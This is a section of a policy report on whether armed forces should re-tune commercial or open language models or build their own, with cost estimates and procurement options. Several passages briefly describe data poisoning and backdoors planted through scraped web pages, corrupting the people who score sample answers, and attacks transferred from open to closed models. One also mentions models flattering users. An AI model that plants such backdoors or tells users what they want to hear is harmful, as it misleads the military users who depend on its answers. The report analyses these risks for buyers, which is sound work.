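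A buyer using open weights gets several of these rights automatically, but nobody is obliged to tell it about newly discovered flaws. The buyer's contract is with the company that installs and re-tunes the model, so that company should warrant the model's ancestry, disclose the data it used to train the adapter and report faults it learns about from other customers.

Congress could make some of these terms standard so that contracting officers wouldn't have to negotiate them each time. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. An auditor could learn from such reports about failures at other customers that no single buyer's tests would reveal, but the reports wouldn't by themselves provide access to a model's internals. Congress usually sets broader purchasing rules in the annual defence authorisation act, as it did with Section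 1513. The act for fiscal 2027 could require audit rights before the security framework under that section is ready.

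## When a purpose-built model is worth its cost

A contract can give an army the right to test, alter and keep a commercial model, but it can't supply training records the developer never kept or change the data the model was trained on. Some critics and companies therefore want separate military models. Training one is worth the money only if it removes a fault that matters for the intended use and that re-tuning, testing or a better contract wouldn't remove.

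Many models with a military label aren't purpose-built. Heidy Khlaaf told Defense One, in remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, that some companies were pitching models already trained on commercial data, not models "purely trained on military data". The Pentagon's versions of ChatGPT and Grok are also adapted civilian products, and they will reach 3 million workers, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

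### Personal data and routes of attack

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue against relying on commercial models to gather intelligence and find targets. Developers train these models partly on personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. When an army uses such a model for surveillance or targeting, data that companies collected for advertising or search can help put someone on a target list.

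The main precedent Khlaaf and colleagues cite is a group of Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which relied on personal data. They hold that these systems' errors contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza, but they acknowledge that none of the three is a general-purpose model. The precedent shows how much harm bad inferences about people can do, but not that scraped text inside a commercial language model has put anyone on a target list.

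An army that trained its own targeting model could leave out data brokers' material and tell an inspector what it had used. But it would probably train on files about named people, since much targeting depends on such files. The model would then still contain personal data, but an intelligence service would have selected it, where otherwise nobody would have. That selection would improve accountability and perhaps accuracy, though the model could still be wrong about individuals.

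Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that commercial models can be attacked in more ways. An attacker can plant text on web pages that developers scrape, or corrupt the work of the people who write and score sample answers. Anyone can also practise attacks on a public model and then try them on a re-tuned military version. Engineers of military systems normally require a documented record of everything that went into a product (traceability), which commercial developers can't fully provide.

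An army that owned its model could vet the scorers, record every source of data and keep the weights secret. Secrecy would offer limited protection, because attackers have already used open models to develop attacks that worked on closed models with different weights.

The more text a model needs, the less control an army has over its training data. Suppose a strong general model trains on 20 trillion tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens each. One person reading a document a minute without a break would need about 38,000 years to check them all. EdgeRunner's 1.6 million military examples, if they average 500 tokens, total 0.8 billion tokens, or 1/25,000 as many. A strong general model built for an army would therefore train mostly on text from the public web, where a few hundred poisoned documents might be enough to plant a backdoor.

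Khlaaf and colleagues write that military-exclusive models would still be inaccurate, and that attackers could still extract training data by studying a model's answers. They want governments to assess whether anyone can develop such models without commercial sources, and whether the results would be more accurate and protect sensitive intelligence. Their argument supports studying these models, but not yet building them. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, and Meredith Whittaker works at Signal, which makes a private messaging app. Neither organisation sells military models, but limits on the collection of personal data would advance the aims of both.

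### What the start-ups claim

Companies that want to build military models make a more practical complaint in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*. Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, co-founded Smack Technologies, which has raised $32 million. He says commercial models can't do the detailed calculations of time and space that a large strike requires, such as which munitions and sensors have to be where, and in what order. Jason Rathje of webAI, another supplier, says armed forces need systems tuned for specific tasks, and control over the model, the data and the machines.

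Two aircraft, for example, may need to arrive together. The first has to fly 600 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour, which takes 45 minutes. The second has to fly 300 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour, which takes 20 minutes, so it must leave 25 minutes after the first. A conventional program gets this right every time if its inputs are right. A language model that writes out the answer may usually get it right but occasionally fail, and training it on military text wouldn't remove the cause of these failures. The model can instead pass the numbers to a planning program, but a commercial model can do that too.

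Markoff's point is stronger for the larger problem of choosing among thousands of combinations of aircraft, sensors and targets. That may call for optimisation software or a model trained by trial and error in a simulator. Either could be purpose-built without being a large language model. Defense One reports no test of Smack's product against a commercial model connected to planning software, so a buyer should ask for one. Markoff also said that "there is no training set for World War Three". He meant that builders need military experts, but the lack of such data also limits what any builder can promise.

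Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran whose firm AIN Ventures invests in defence start-ups, argues that a model 85% as capable as GPT-5 beats it when troops can't reach the data centre. If "85% as capable" meant doing 85% as many jobs correctly, the local model would be better for any unit whose link was down more than 15% of the time. This is a good argument for running a small model on the user's own machine, but not for training one from scratch. Williams says the start-ups "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI" but are adapting open-source models for classified use.

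Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander at the defence company IntelliGenesis, complains that the big commercial models tell users what they want to hear. His company is working on a framework to make models challenge users' assumptions. The fault comes partly from the vendor, because the people who score sample answers may reward agreement. An army that scored the answers itself could reward candour, but it would have to choose its scorers carefully, because officers may like agreement too. Defense One points out that hiring veterans to build a model doesn't stop it from sounding confident when it is wrong.

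### Specialising earlier in training

In their study of refusals, FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI conclude that the long-term solution is "to design a military LLM from the ground up". The approach they describe is less extensive, because someone else could still have done the general training. They want the army or its contractor to carry out all of the later training, without the civilian examples that teach refusals. They think this might also require "mid-training", an earlier stage in which the model learns from a large amount of selected text.

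Refusals come from the vendor's choices in later training, so an army that did that training itself could teach the model only the refusals it wanted. Removing refusals from a finished model damages its other abilities. When EdgeRunner's researchers raised their model's answer rate to 93%, its scores on military tasks fell by about 14%.

But the army would inherit any poisoned data or slant from the general training. It would also have to make the model into a reliable assistant, a task for which vendors can use feedback from millions of users. The researchers' employer sells military models and would gain if armies accepted the argument. FitzGerald and colleagues wrote in their earlier paper that they were already experimenting with first-stage training on the company's own military texts and studying models with as few as half a billion weights.

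### What ownership doesn't solve

Complete training records could help an auditor trace a model's behaviour to its data, but they wouldn't make its internals readable. If a model played down reports from one village, the auditor could search the records for the village's name, which is usually impossible with a commercial model, and might find the documents that caused it. The records wouldn't show how the model's billions of weights turned those documents into that answer, so the auditor would still need the same imperfect tools to examine the weights.

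A purpose-built model could even behave worse in new situations. Wars bring unfamiliar weapons, places and slang, and a model trained mainly on one army's past operations has a narrower base than one trained on the web. It would also start with no record of use. Civilians find faults in commercial models every day, including some that would matter to an army. Far fewer people would use the army's own model, so rare faults could stay hidden for longer.

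One model trained on an army's whole archive would also break the need-to-know rule. Brian Raymond of the data company Unstructured says in Fortune (2026) that "compartmentalization goes out the window". The army could instead train a separate model for each group of cleared users, but it would then pay for training and testing several times.

### What each course costs

Developers rarely publish the full cost of a model, but the computing for a final training run is easy to estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each token and each weight in use. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $3 an hour (both assumptions), then

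cost = $3 × (6 × weights in use × tokens) / (1.44 × 10^18)

where the last number is what the chip can do in an hour. For a model like Beam, which uses 23 billion weights per token, 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 million chip-hours and cost $5.8 million. Reflection's practice stage, four weeks on 10,500 chips, took about 7.1 million chip-hours, or $21 million at the same price. Together they come to about $27 million.

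The table applies the formula to four courses. The staff numbers are guesses, at an assumed $300,000 per person per year.

| Course | Example | Computing for the final run | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a strong general model | A model like Beam, on 20 trillion tokens plus practice tasks | $27 million | 300 people for two years: $180 million |
| Continue the pretraining of an open model | Beam, on 100 billion more tokens, plus new assistant training | $2.1 million | 30 people for a year: $9 million |
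| Build a small specialised model | A translation model with 1 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens | $1,250 | 10 people for a year: $3 million |
| Fully re-tune an open model | A model with 20 billion weights, on 8 billion tokens | $2,000 | 10 people for six months: $1.5 million |

In continued pretraining, the extra text accounts for only about $29,000. The rest is for the new assistant training, assuming it takes a tenth of the computing used in Reflection's practice stage. In all four courses, salaries cost several times as much as the chips for the final run, and the time of the linguists, officers and analysts who prepare and check data would be an additional cost.

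A final run is also only part of the computing. Forty re-tuning runs of the size in the table would still cost only about $80,000, but the difference is much larger for a general model. Reflection has signed for $7.3 billion of computing capacity, about 270 times the $27 million, though some of it may go to later models and to serving customers. According to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, France's defence AI strategy received €130 million in the 2024 budget, which is less than the $207 million for a general model even without failed experiments.

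Computing with secret data is more expensive because an army can't send the data to whichever public data centre is cheapest. Suppose one chip, with its share of the server, the network and a guarded building, costs $50,000. The same money would rent a chip for 1.9 years, so buying pays only if the army keeps its chips busy for about two years. France has invested in ASGARD, a classified supercomputer for AI. An army could reduce the bill by training a model on public text elsewhere, then moving the weights to its secure site to train on secret data.

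A purpose-built model also falls behind the best closed models. The best open models trail them by roughly seven months. If an army's team could match the best open model on the day it started, and took a year to train and approve its own, the new model would enter service about 19 months behind. After two years of use without replacement, it would be 43 months behind. An army that re-tunes open models gets a newer base for the price of re-tuning and testing.

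Each new base model can also require reworking the software around it, which Scientific American calls the hardest part of removing Claude from the Pentagon. An army that owns its model, or has a permanent copy of open weights, can at least choose when to do this work.

Usage fees could change the comparison. EdgeRunner estimated in 2025 that a year's use would cost $249 per person for ordinary questions and $6,273 for heavy use of agents. For 3 million users, the annual total would be $747 million at the lower rate and almost $19 billion at the higher one. A buyer that large would negotiate a discount, and most staff wouldn't use a model so heavily, but the savings from avoiding these fees could still pay for a purpose-built model. However, those savings would come from running a model on the army's own machines, so a re-tuned open-weight model would save the same fees without the cost of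 general training.

### Courses between buying and building

The Pentagon has guarded against depending on one vendor mainly through agreements with eight companies, which DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May. These agreements help if a vendor withdraws, but they protect less against faults that the models share, since the models' developers may have scraped the same poisoned pages.

Using a model with published training data, such as Abu Dhabi's K2-V2 or Nvidia's small Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, can resolve some doubts about origin without a new training programme. An auditor can look up which sources describe a disputed border. If the model is small enough, the auditor could also remove a suspicious source, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Most of the data still comes from other people, and someone would have to repeat the training to prove that the developer published all of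 it. An army would also have to accept some loss of capability.

An army can also use a small specialised model for one task and a general one for drafting. Drafting routine letters takes a broad command of language but little secrecy, which suits a commercial model. Translating one enemy's radio traffic takes a narrow skill, secret examples and a machine near the front, which suits a small model. Staff could approve every source of the 100 billion training tokens, though they couldn't read every document. Testers could cover more of the likely inputs than for a general assistant. The small model might still miss an idiom that a large one would catch, so the army should first give both the same 1,000 messages and have native speakers mark the results.

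Allies could share the cost. Ten countries splitting $207 million equally would pay about $21 million each, but they would have to agree on what the model should refuse and who could hold the weights. If they trained it on their combined secrets, each country could extract the others' secrets. They could avoid this by sharing an unclassified base model, to which each country adds its own secret adapter at home. Shared testing would cost less and might achieve more. If ten armies each marked 3,000 cases for the same tool in the same job, together they would have the roughly 30,000 needed to support a limit of 1 failure in 10,000. The result would not cover the separate national adapters.

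France has chosen a national supplier. In March 2025, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced that its AI agency, AMIAD, had signed a memorandum with the Paris company Mistral. A three-year framework agreement followed in December, giving the armed forces and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission access to Mistral's models and services (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). Mistral said it would run its products on France's own infrastructure and fine-tune models on defence data. The two are also researching robotics and embedded systems (Mistral AI, 2026, *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral*).

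By this description, France is mainly re-tuning commercial models, with a supplier under its own jurisdiction. Army Recognition argues that this avoids exposure to US laws on data and cloud services, which is an advantage for a European force. The trade publication also claims that France gains more control over how the models behave, but it doesn't supply the test results needed to support this. Neither its account nor Marchandon's mentions a right to examine Mistral's training data. Relying on one national champion could also repeat the dependence that the Pentagon regretted, unless France keeps permanent copies of the weights and the means to re-tune them without Mistral.

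### Which uses justify building

The table compares a competent existing model with a purpose-built one for four uses. The army would have to test either model, so the third column covers only the evidence that owning a purpose-built one would add.

| Use | Evidence missing for an existing model | Would a purpose-built model supply it? | Reasonable course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Error rates on the dialects, slang and code words in real intercepts, as marked by native speakers | No, but training on the army's own examples may lower the error rate, and known sources reduce doubts about tampering | Test existing models first; build a small specialised one if they fail on the army's languages |
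| Intelligence summary | The rate of serious omissions in recent reports, resistance to planted text, and grounds for ruling out a hidden slant | Partly: training records could help to trace a slant, but wouldn't show omissions or resistance to attack | Re-tune an open-weight model and give analysts the original reports |
| Planning | Comparisons with officers' plans under deadlines and in unfamiliar situations | No: ownership doesn't show good judgement | Let an existing model draft options, use separate software for times and distances, and have officers decide |
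| Target nomination | Tens of thousands of cases with reliable records of who and what was there, and proof that reviewers catch errors independently | No: it could document the use of personal data, but the missing cases would still be missing | Use neither to nominate targets until that evidence exists |
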